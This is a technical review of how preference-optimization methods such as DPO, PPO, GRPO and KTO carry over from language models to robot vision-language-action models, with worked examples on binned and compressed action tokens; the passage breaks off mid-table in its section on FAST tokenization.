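# Preference Optimization for Robot Actions: Action Tokens, Continuous Control and Vision-Language-Action Models

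## Vision-language-action models and the preference objectives built for text

Preference optimization methods train a model on judgements of its outputs, most often that one output is better than another. Chatbot developers use them to turn a model that continues text into one whose answers people like. Robotics researchers now apply the same methods to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The methods carry over assumptions from text, where a model picks each word from a finite list and assigns an exact probability to every entry. A robot arm, however, moves through continuous space, and where it ends up depends partly on friction, contact and chance.

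### What a VLA takes in and puts out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images, an instruction and often the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, to robot actions. Its developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the demonstrated actions. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a design that these models share, in which a backbone encodes the scene and the instruction, and an action head turns the encoding into motor commands.

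For a single arm, one action is often seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the model predicts again. For models that write actions as tokens, *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes each chunk as a series of actions and each action as a series of tokens. Each token typically stands for one dimension of the movement, so a chunk of eight seven-number actions contains 56 tokens. The paper's simulator executes the whole chunk and returns only the observation from the last step.

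VLAs output actions in three main forms: binned tokens, compressed tokens and continuous values. Binning divides each action dimension into intervals, usually 256, and assigns each a token, so the model predicts a movement much as it would predict a word. Compressed tokens encode a whole chunk of actions in fewer symbols than binning needs. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that the FAST tokenizer does this with the discrete cosine transform. Continuous heads output the numbers directly, and many recent systems do this with a diffusion or flow process that turns random noise into an action chunk.

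*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes token prediction as the early approach and diffusion or flow heads, which produce continuous output, as the more recent one. Robot models have therefore been moving away from the token format that the preference methods were designed for.

Much of the evidence on these models comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on instruction. LIBERO measures the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot does what it was instructed to do. Its main suites vary the scene layout (Spatial), the objects (Object) or the task (Goal), or require several steps in sequence (Long). Zang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring a single model to 98.11% success across 130 LIBERO tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. Gaps of a point or two between strong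 methods are weak evidence of a real difference unless they come from many trials. The success rate also doesn't reflect how well the robot moves, so a smooth grasp and a clumsy one count the same if the bowl ends up on the plate both times.

### From comparisons to a reward

SFT needs someone to demonstrate the right action or write the right answer. People can often say which of two answers is better even when an expert demonstration would be hard to get, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for training on relative judgements.

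Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such judgements. Early work on RLHF focused on control (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*), and its wide use in language models came later. In the text version, the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

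The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Nothing but the gap matters. As Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, point out, comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt. DPO depends on this freedom.

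A reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones people compared. If training pushed the language model towards high scores and nothing else, it would drift to strange answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

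Here $\pi$ is the policy, the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the trained policy produces, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors write that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

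### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution. Reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

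The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ adds up the reweighted probabilities of all possible answers, so that $\pi^*$ sums to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

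The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and his co-authors turn it round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome constant depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so for two answers to one prompt $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

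$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the dataset. The logarithm of the trained probability over the reference probability is the log-ratio, and $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the implicit reward of an answer.

A small example shows how $\log Z$ cancels. For the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", suppose the reference policy answers Canberra with probability 0.30, Sydney with 0.60 and Melbourne with 0.10. Let the true reward be 2 for Canberra and 0 for the others, with $\beta = 1$. The reweighted values are 2.217, 0.600 and 0.100, so $Z = 2.917$ and the optimal policy gives Canberra 0.760, Sydney 0.206 and Melbourne 0.034. The log-ratio is then 0.93 for Canberra and −1.07 for Sydney. Both are below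 the true reward by $\log Z = 1.07$, so their difference equals the true reward gap of 2.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on the pair is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose a few updates move the policy's probabilities for Canberra and Sydney to 0.45 each. The log-ratios are now 0.405 and −0.288, the margin is 0.693, and the loss falls to 0.405. The update also weakens as the margin grows, because DPO scales the gradient on each pair by the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward, which has dropped from one half to one third. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors found that a version without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

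The loss depends only on the margin. A policy that gave Canberra 0.20, Sydney 0.20 and Melbourne 0.60 would have log-ratios of −0.405 and −1.099, so it would have the same margin of 0.693 and the same loss, even though the correct answer has become less likely and most of the probability is now on an answer that was not in the comparison. *From r to Q* reports that when DPO follows SFT, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both tend to fall while the gap between them widens. The paper explains that the implicit reward, averaged over the reference policy's own answers, equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average must fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. If SFT used the preferred answers, as is common, their probability drops.

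DPO became popular for text mostly because it is simple. In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, it beat PPO-based RLHF, the standard reinforcement-learning method, at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Later comparisons are less favorable to DPO. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model both ways and measured a length-controlled win rate of 17.40% for DPO and 19.47% for PPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that DPO needs less compute and is more stable than RLHF, but is weaker on prompts unlike its training data and more sensitive to noisy labels.

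### PPO, GRPO and KTO

Classic RLHF maximizes the penalized reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO collects outputs from the current policy, then updates the policy several times on the same batch. For every action it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old one, and multiplies it by the advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The objective is the average of

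$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth does not improve the objective any further. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for larger changes. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the ratio can still leave the interval.

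*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. The average normalized score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The actions in these tasks were continuous, but PPO still worked because the policy was a Gaussian distribution, whose density is easy to compute. Flow heads are therefore difficult for these methods because of how they generate an action, not simply because the action is continuous.

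PPO needs a learned value function, which estimates the reward still to come, to compute its advantages. In language models this is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), scores each one, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation to get the advantages. If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the good ones get an advantage of +1 and the bad ones −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the scores don't differ, so the group provides no reward signal. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds the penalty for diverging from the reference policy directly to the loss.

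Pairs and groups are not the only possible feedback. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs a single output and a label, good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Writing $r_\theta$ for the log-ratio of an output, the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v$, with

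$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good output,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{for a bad output.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance the two classes, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, so raising a good output's probability helps only to the extent that the increase exceeds the policy's overall drift from the reference. Estimating $z_0$ from new samples would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. This estimate is biased but quick to compute.

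KTO performs strongly on text. With the Zephyr chat model, it scored 53.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO, and it still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO outperformed DPO even with up to 90% of the good examples discarded. Its known weakness is that outputs with extreme log-ratios contribute almost nothing to the gradient. This protects against wrong labels, but it also means the model may not learn from hard, important examples. KTO is attractive for robots because the success or failure of each attempt provides a label. But it still uses the log-ratio, so it needs the probability of each output.

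### Text as a chain of decisions

DPO's derivation treats a complete answer as one action. But a language model generates an answer one token at a time, so the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer's log-probability and implicit reward are therefore both sums over its tokens.

*From r to Q* sets this up as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. In this process the optimal policy satisfies, at every step,

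$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best penalized reward still obtainable from state $s$. Add the equation up over a whole answer. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, the value at the end is zero, and the sum of the implicit rewards comes to the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Two answers to one prompt share the starting state $s_0$, so this last term cancels just as $Z(x)$ did, and the DPO loss returns unchanged.

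In the token view, a judgement on a whole answer can, in principle, assign credit to individual tokens within it. To look for this effect, Rafailov, Hejna and their co-authors planted a wrong salary and a wrong job level in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. A DPO-trained model gave the false tokens low implicit rewards and left the rewards of most other tokens nearly unchanged. These were chosen examples, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure it. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with PPO, using the token log-ratios of a DPO model as rewards for individual tokens and a small reward model to score whole answers. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from PPO's 19.47% to 27.00%.

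Both derivations assume that the chosen token fully determines the next state, as it does in text. Zhong and colleagues also give the general case, where an extra term remains whenever the environment is itself random. *From r to Q* interprets the model's raw outputs as estimates of future reward. This interpretation does not generally hold in continuous spaces, although the paper extends many of its results to diffusion models.

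### What the objectives need

Four conditions make these objectives work on text, and the following sections test each of them on robots.

All the methods need a computable log-probability. PPO and GRPO divide a new probability by an old one, while DPO and KTO compare the policy's probability with the reference model's. A language model can compute the log-probability of a given answer in a single forward pass, and so can a VLA that outputs actions as binned tokens. A VLA with a flow head needs more computation to get the log-probability of an action.

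The probability of an output also has to track its quality. DPO's derivation does not assume this, and the algebra holds however badly the reference policy ranks its answers. But the loss is computed only on labelled outputs, and the probabilities of other outputs change because they depend on the same network weights. Training helps when shifting probability towards the preferred output also improves behaviour. With binned actions, the token next to the right one may be a harmless miss and a distant one a collision, but the log-probability of the right token does not depend on which of them the model favours instead.

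DPO needs two outputs from the same context, since otherwise neither $Z(x)$ nor $V^*(s_0)$ cancels. GRPO needs a whole group of outputs from the same context, while PPO and KTO can use just one. Generating another answer from a chatbot only takes more computing time, but getting another attempt from a robot requires resetting the scene, for example by putting a cup back exactly where it stood.

When DPO compares sequences of decisions instead of single outputs, it matters that each action has a predictable result. Text meets this condition because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Robot actions often don't, since a gripper closing on a cup sometimes lifts it and sometimes knocks it over. PPO, which Schulman and colleagues built for agents acting in an environment, does not require predictable results.

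## Binned action tokens and why token probability does not track motion error

Binned action tokens have exact probabilities, as words do, so DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO can run on them unchanged. But the bins have an order, and the training loss does not depend on it, so an error of less than half a millimetre can produce the same loss as one of five centimetres.

### From a movement to a token and back

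*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) divides each continuous dimension of an action into 256 equal bins, numbered from 0 to 255. Its actions have eight entries, the usual seven for a single arm and one to end the episode. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with 7 billion parameters, also uses 256 bins but has seven entries. RT-2's bins span the full range of values in the data, so a few extreme demonstrations can make every bin wider. OpenVLA's bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the model can only approximate a movement beyond those limits with the first or last bin.

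Suppose the sideways movements in the training data range from −50 to +50 mm per step. Dividing this 100 mm range into 256 bins makes each bin 0.39 mm wide. A movement of 4.8 mm is 54.8 mm above the lower limit, so it falls in bin 140. The software typically converts the token back into a movement by taking the centre of the bin, here 4.88 mm, which differs from the original by 0.08 mm. This difference is the quantization error, and in this example it cannot exceed half a bin width, about 0.2 mm.

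An error of that size hardly matters when a robot puts a bowl on a plate, but it may when the robot pushes a pin into a tight hole. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, measured how much error three simulated tasks tolerate by adding growing noise to the actions of a continuous policy. Success on the Can and Square tasks began to fall at fairly small errors, while the Lift task tolerated much larger ones. Developers who need finer steps can add bins. *CLAP* (2026) uses 1,000 per dimension, which would reduce the bin width in the example to 0.1 mm.

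Each bin also needs an entry in the language model's vocabulary. One of RT-2's two base models already had a separate token for every integer up to 1000, so Brohan and colleagues used those tokens for the bins. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least used entries. OpenVLA overwrites the last 256 entries of the Llama vocabulary, because Llama reserves only 100 spare tokens. When RT-2 controls a robot, its software restricts the choice to valid action tokens, so the model cannot answer with a word.

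Models such as the one in *BlockVLA* (2026) put the tokens of a whole chunk into one sequence. Usually, the seven tokens of the first time step come first, then those of the second, and so on. *OAT* (2026) points out that this order is only a way of writing the numbers down and does not rank the tokens by importance. Long chunks also require a lot of computation, since they can take hundreds of tokens.

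### What the training loss counts as a miss

During supervised fine-tuning, the loss on each token is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated bin. The other bins affect the loss only through their combined probability, $1 - p$. The table shows three possible predictions when the demonstrated bin is 140 and each bin is 0.39 mm wide.

| Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy | Average motion error |
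|---|---|---|
| 0.30 on bin 140, 0.70 on bin 141 | 1.20 | 0.27 mm |
| 0.30 on bin 140, 0.70 on bin 240 | 1.20 | 27 mm |
| 0.40 on bin 140, 0.60 on bin 240 | 0.92 | 23 mm |

The first two predictions have the same loss, although one has a hundred times the motion error. The third has the lowest loss but still misses by more than 2 cm on average, so the loss can even rank a worse movement above a better one. Tang and Agrawal (2019), in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, trace this to the encoding, which treats each bin as a separate category. The cross-entropy between a bin and its neighbour therefore equals that between the bin and one two steps away.

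A model can still learn the order of the bins from its data. People demonstrating a task in similar scenes move slightly differently each time, so neighbouring bins appear as targets for similar images. The model learns to spread its probability over these bins in a smooth peak, although no term in the loss preserves that shape.

Token accuracy also doesn't measure the size of motion errors. *OpenVLA* reports that real robot performance kept improving until accuracy on the training tokens passed 95%. This took far more passes through the data than language models usually get, with 27 in the final run. If token errors were independent, 95% accuracy would mean that only about 70% of seven-token actions were entirely correct. A robot that works well at that level is probably making mostly small errors, but the accuracy figure can't confirm this. *PoLAR* (2026) describes a more informative check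 for learned action codes, which measures how far each of a VLA's wrong tokens lies from the correct code and compares the decoded movements.

*E0* (2025) argues that treating bins as unrelated categories makes robots more precise, because a regression loss penalizes near misses so lightly that the model learns blurred, averaged movements. Categories can also represent two good options at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Tang and Agrawal showed this on a one-step problem whose reward had two peaks, where all their policies with 11 bins found the best solution and four of five Gaussian policies got stuck at a worse one. This is a good reason to prefer bins to a single Gaussian, but not to discard their order, since policies in the same paper that kept the categories and restored the order did better still when trained with PPO.

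Token probability can still help identify good actions. In *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a continuous action head propose 16 chunks, converted each into compressed tokens, and executed the chunk with the highest average log-probability under the model's backbone. Compared with executing a single sample from the same model, this raised average LIBERO success from 93.9% to 96.8% for one model and from 96.5% to 98.4% for another. In real-world tests on familiar tasks, the first model's success rate rose from 49.5% to 71.4%. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that actions common in expert demonstrations are also more useful. The results show that likelihood can separate better chunks from worse ones, but not that it can rank two movements 0.4 mm apart.

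Token probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls a robot policy calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the trials where it reports 80% confidence, and finds that VLAs fall short of this. Binning may contribute, because a model that spreads its probability over four adjacent bins gives none of them a high probability, even if any of the four would work.

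### One DPO step on one token

Preference training has the same problem and can make it worse. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it the token probability mismatch. To address it, they weight each training sample by its decoded motion error.

An example with two actions that differ in one token shows the effect of plain DPO. The policy gives probability 0.30 to bin 140, the preferred action's token, and 0.28 to bin 141, the rejected action's token. All other bins have a combined probability of 0.42.

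The network computes a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for every bin, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The sum in the denominator is the same for both bins, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$\log p_{140} - \log p_{141} = z_{140} - z_{141}.$$

The DPO gradient therefore raises the logit of bin 140, lowers that of bin 141 by the same amount, and leaves the other logits unchanged. Suppose training moves each by 1. The weight of bin 140 grows from 0.30 to $0.30e = 0.815$, that of bin 141 shrinks from 0.28 to $0.28/e = 0.103$, and the other bins' total weight stays at 0.42. Dividing by the new total of 1.338 gives probabilities of 0.61 for bin 140, 0.08 for bin 141 and 0.31 for the other bins combined.

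The change looks odd once the neighbours are in view. The table splits the 0.42 so that the policy begins with a smooth peak.

| Bin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 138 and below | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 139 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 140 (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 141 (rejected) | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 142 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 143 and above | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Bin 142 is now more likely than bin 141, although it lies further from the preferred movement. The step has created a dip in probability at bin 141, right beside the best action. This dip has no physical basis, since a robot that does well with a movement of 4.88 mm will almost never fail with 5.27 mm.

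At the start of training, DPO's gradient on the logits of the preferred and rejected bins has the same size whichever bin the person rejected. If the person had rejected bin 240, which had a probability of 0.001, the same step would have lowered that probability by less than 0.001. DPO therefore removes the most probability when the rejected bin was likely, and in a smooth peak the likely bins are the neighbours of the preferred one. Such pairs will be common because rejected actions often come from the policy itself.

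This example moves the logits directly, but a real update changes weights that all bins and scenes share. In a typical output layer, the logit of bin $i$ is $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the network's internal summary of the scene and the tokens so far, and $w_i$ is that bin's vector. A DPO step pushes $h$ along $w_{140} - w_{141}$, which can raise or lower any other bin's logit, depending on that bin's vector. If neighbouring bins have similar vectors, this difference is small, so the change in $h$ does little to separate them. The step also moves $w_{141}$ away from $h$, which makes bin 141 less likely in every scene with a similar summary, including scenes where it is the right choice. The dip in probability at bin 141 could therefore be shallower in a trained VLA than in the table, or it could spread to other scenes.

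### When two actions differ early

Like a language model, a VLA that generates its tokens one at a time computes each token's probability given the tokens before it. The effect of a preference therefore depends on where in the token sequence the preferred and rejected actions differ.

If two actions differ only in the gripper token, which comes last, the six tokens before it are identical and follow identical prefixes. Their log-ratios cancel, and DPO acts only on the gripper token. Suppose instead that the actions differ only in the first token, which is bin 140 in the preferred action and bin 180 in the rejected one. If the second token is bin 100 in both, the model scores it after 140 in one action and after 180 in the other. These are different probabilities, so their log-ratios don't cancel once training has begun. DPO makes bin 100 more likely after 140 and less likely after 180, although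 the person's choice had nothing to do with the second dimension. The same happens to every later token. In a chunk of eight actions and 56 tokens, a difference in the first token changes the prefix of the other 55.

Sometimes this is right, because the best second movement can depend on the first. For example, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left needs a different path from one that passes it on the right. But one comparison can't show whether the dependence is real or just a result of token order. The damage is limited partly because the two contexts contain the same images and instruction, so the opposite updates partly cancel through the shared weights. Also, the lower probability after bin 180 matters only when the policy chooses bin 180, which DPO also makes less likely.

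Researchers working on language models have tried to set more precisely how much each token should count. *MuSC* (2025) gives a version of the DPO loss in which every token has its own weight. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that standard DPO counts all rejected tokens alike, whether or not they caused the rejection, and it reduces the weight of tokens when penalizing them would interfere with preferred behaviour. On a robot, a rejected token that has the same value as the preferred action in the same dimension would be an obvious candidate for a low weight.

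Prefixes also matter during execution. In a study of learned tokenizers, Chen, Ji and their co-authors found that policies often produce token sequences that never occur in the encoded demonstrations. Some of these decode to sensible movements, but the usual training, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, doesn't limit how bad the others can be. With bins, neighbouring tokens decode to similar movements, so choosing a nearby token causes only a small error in that dimension. The wrong token still becomes part of the prefix for everything that follows, and a model that generates tokens from left to right can't go back to correct it.

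### Putting the order back

Developers can avoid the mismatch by dropping action tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that outputs continuous numbers, and trains it to minimize the size of the error. But the network predicts a single value without assigning it a probability, so DPO cannot compute its log-ratio. Other methods keep the bins and encode their order in the training target, the token embeddings or the output layer.

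Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*, changed the target. Instead of putting all the probability on the demonstrated value $x$, they give each value $v$ a share that falls with its distance $d$:

$$p_d(v) = \frac{e^{-d(v,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{v'} e^{-d(v',x)/\tau}}.$$

With squared distance and $\tau = 1$, the correct value gets a probability of 0.56, each neighbour 0.21, and each value two steps away 0.01. The formula matches the optimal policy in the DPO derivation, with negative distance as the reward and a uniform reference policy, but here the reward comes from a demonstration rather than a comparison. Chung and colleagues add the distance term to the ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1.

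They tested it on VIMABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, by changing only the loss of an existing robot model. With about 1,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.9% at the easier of two test levels and from 46.2% to 51.5% at the harder one. With 100,000 examples, the gains shrank to 1.0 and 1.5 points. A control that put extra weight on number tokens without using distance gave no consistent gain, so the distances seem to help. The small gains are uncertain because the results come from single or limited runs.

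A toy experiment in the same paper, in which a language model learns linear regression, gives weaker support for the distance-aware target. The average error was 0.113 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.092 with the full method. Replacing the distance-aware target with plain label smoothing, which gives every wrong value the same small share of probability, still achieved two thirds of that improvement, with an error of 0.099.

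Research on driving has produced similar targets. *TrajTok* (2025), a report on traffic simulation, divides the smoothing share among wrong tokens in inverse proportion to their squared distance from the true path. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) splits the target between the nearest bin centres, so a value a quarter of the way from one centre to the next gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the model reproduces these weights exactly, the weighted average of the bin centres equals the original value, with no quantization error. But the action is then a blend of several bins, and DPO no longer has a single token to score. All these targets are used for imitation learning. Chung and colleagues also used theirs to train a reward model for text, but not to train a policy on preferences.

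Ordered embeddings give neighbouring action bins similar token vectors. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, did this before robot training by assigning neighbouring bins to vocabulary entries with similar characters. They report that this shortens training considerably, citing 9,216 GPU hours for MolmoAct against 50,000 for GR00T N1.5. But GR00T N1.5 is a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

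*DFM-VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains the vectors to reflect the order of the values. Its tokenizer has 2,001 values per dimension, and the loss penalizes any case where a nearer value has a more distant vector. The model starts from random tokens and revises the whole chunk repeatedly, using the distances between vectors to guide each change. Adding the tokenizer raised LIBERO success from 96.7% to 98.0%, and the average number of instructions completed in a row on the CALVIN benchmark from 4.44 to 4.58 out of five. The version without it uses compressed FAST tokens, so the test changes the whole encoding, not just the order of the vectors. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera, lighting and other conditions, the reported gain is exactly 4.4 points in each of seven categories. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so this result deserves little weight.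 Both papers train their models by imitation.

Tang and Agrawal changed the output layer of a reinforcement learning policy. Their network produces one raw output $L_i$ per bin, and the final logit of a bin is, up to a constant, the sum of the raw outputs from the first bin up to that one. The logits of adjacent bins therefore share all but one of their terms. The layer can still represent several peaks, and it improved PPO on simulated control tasks. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and allows only one peak. This prevents an unlikely bin from sitting between two likely ones, even when moving left and moving right are both good actions and the actions between them are not.

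The DPO example comes out differently in Tang and Agrawal's layer, where the logits of bins 140 and 141 differ by the single raw output $L_{141}$. DPO lowers that output, which reduces the probability of bin 141 and every bin above it. The same change in the margin as before moves the probabilities of bins 139 to 142 from 0.15, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.15 to 0.26, 0.52, 0.07 and 0.04. The loss is also the same, but the distribution has no hole at bin 141. The policy has shifted towards smaller movements, which is sensible if the rejected action went too far but an overreaction if the 0.4 mm difference didn't matter. Tang and Agrawal trained small networks on rewards and got their best results with 7 to 15 bins per dimension. They did not test preference losses or a VLA with 256 bins.

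## Compressed and learned action tokenizers

A binned token stands for one dimension of a movement at one time step, so DPO raises or lowers the probability of a specific part of the movement. But binned sequences are long. A two-armed robot that folds shirts at 50 actions per second needs 700 binned tokens for one second of motion. Compressed tokenizers encode that second in about 50 tokens, and learned tokenizers can encode a short chunk in eight. These tokens no longer each stand for one dimension at one time step, so a preference loss affects the robot's behaviour differently.

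### Why fast control defeats binning

A model that generates tokens from left to right learns only from the information each token adds to the earlier ones, and at high sampling rates each token of a smooth motion adds very little. Suppose a joint moves steadily through half its range in one second, crossing 128 of its 256 bins. At 5 actions per second, each token for this joint differs from the previous one by about 26 bins. At 50 per second, the difference is two or three bins, and at 800, most tokens repeat the previous one. The model can then reach a low loss by copying the previous token, without learning from the images where the joint should go.

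In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) used a toy problem to show that binning each value separately can fail at high sampling rates. They trained a small transformer to predict a smooth curve through four given points, with each value on the curve put into one of 256 bins. They sampled the curves at 25 to 800 points per sequence. The error was small at low rates and rose steeply at higher ones, until the model repeated the first value. The curves were equally difficult at every rate, so the encoding must have caused the failure. In their robot tests, policies with binned tokens made no progress on clearing a table at 20 actions per second or folding T-shirts at 50.

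Binning can work well at lower control rates. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs with a 3-billion-parameter backbone on LIBERO, where the robot takes 10 actions per second. The success rate was 89.5% with 70 binned tokens for each one-second chunk, compared with 92.4% with FAST tokens.

### FAST on a small chunk

FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization) compresses a chunk of actions before the model learns to predict it. For example, in a chunk with four time steps and two dimensions, the robot might move sideways by 10, 20, 25 and 25 mm, and upward by 5 mm at every step.

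The tokenizer first normalizes each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1. If those percentiles are −50 and +50 mm, the sideways movements become 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and every upward movement becomes 0.1.

It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each dimension separately. The transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, rewrites a series of $N$ values as a sum of $N$ cosine waves, from slow to fast. In a common normalization, the coefficient of wave $k$ is

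$$c_k = s_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(n+\tfrac{1}{2})\,k}{N}\right), \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{1/N}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{2/N} \ \text{ for } k \geq 1.$$

The coefficient $c_0$ reflects the average of the series, $c_1$ roughly reflects its slope, and the rest reflect its faster changes. Multiplying the coefficients by 10 and rounding them turns the small ones into zeros.

| Stage | Sideways | Upward |
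|---|---|---|
| Movement in mm | 10, 20, 25, 25 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
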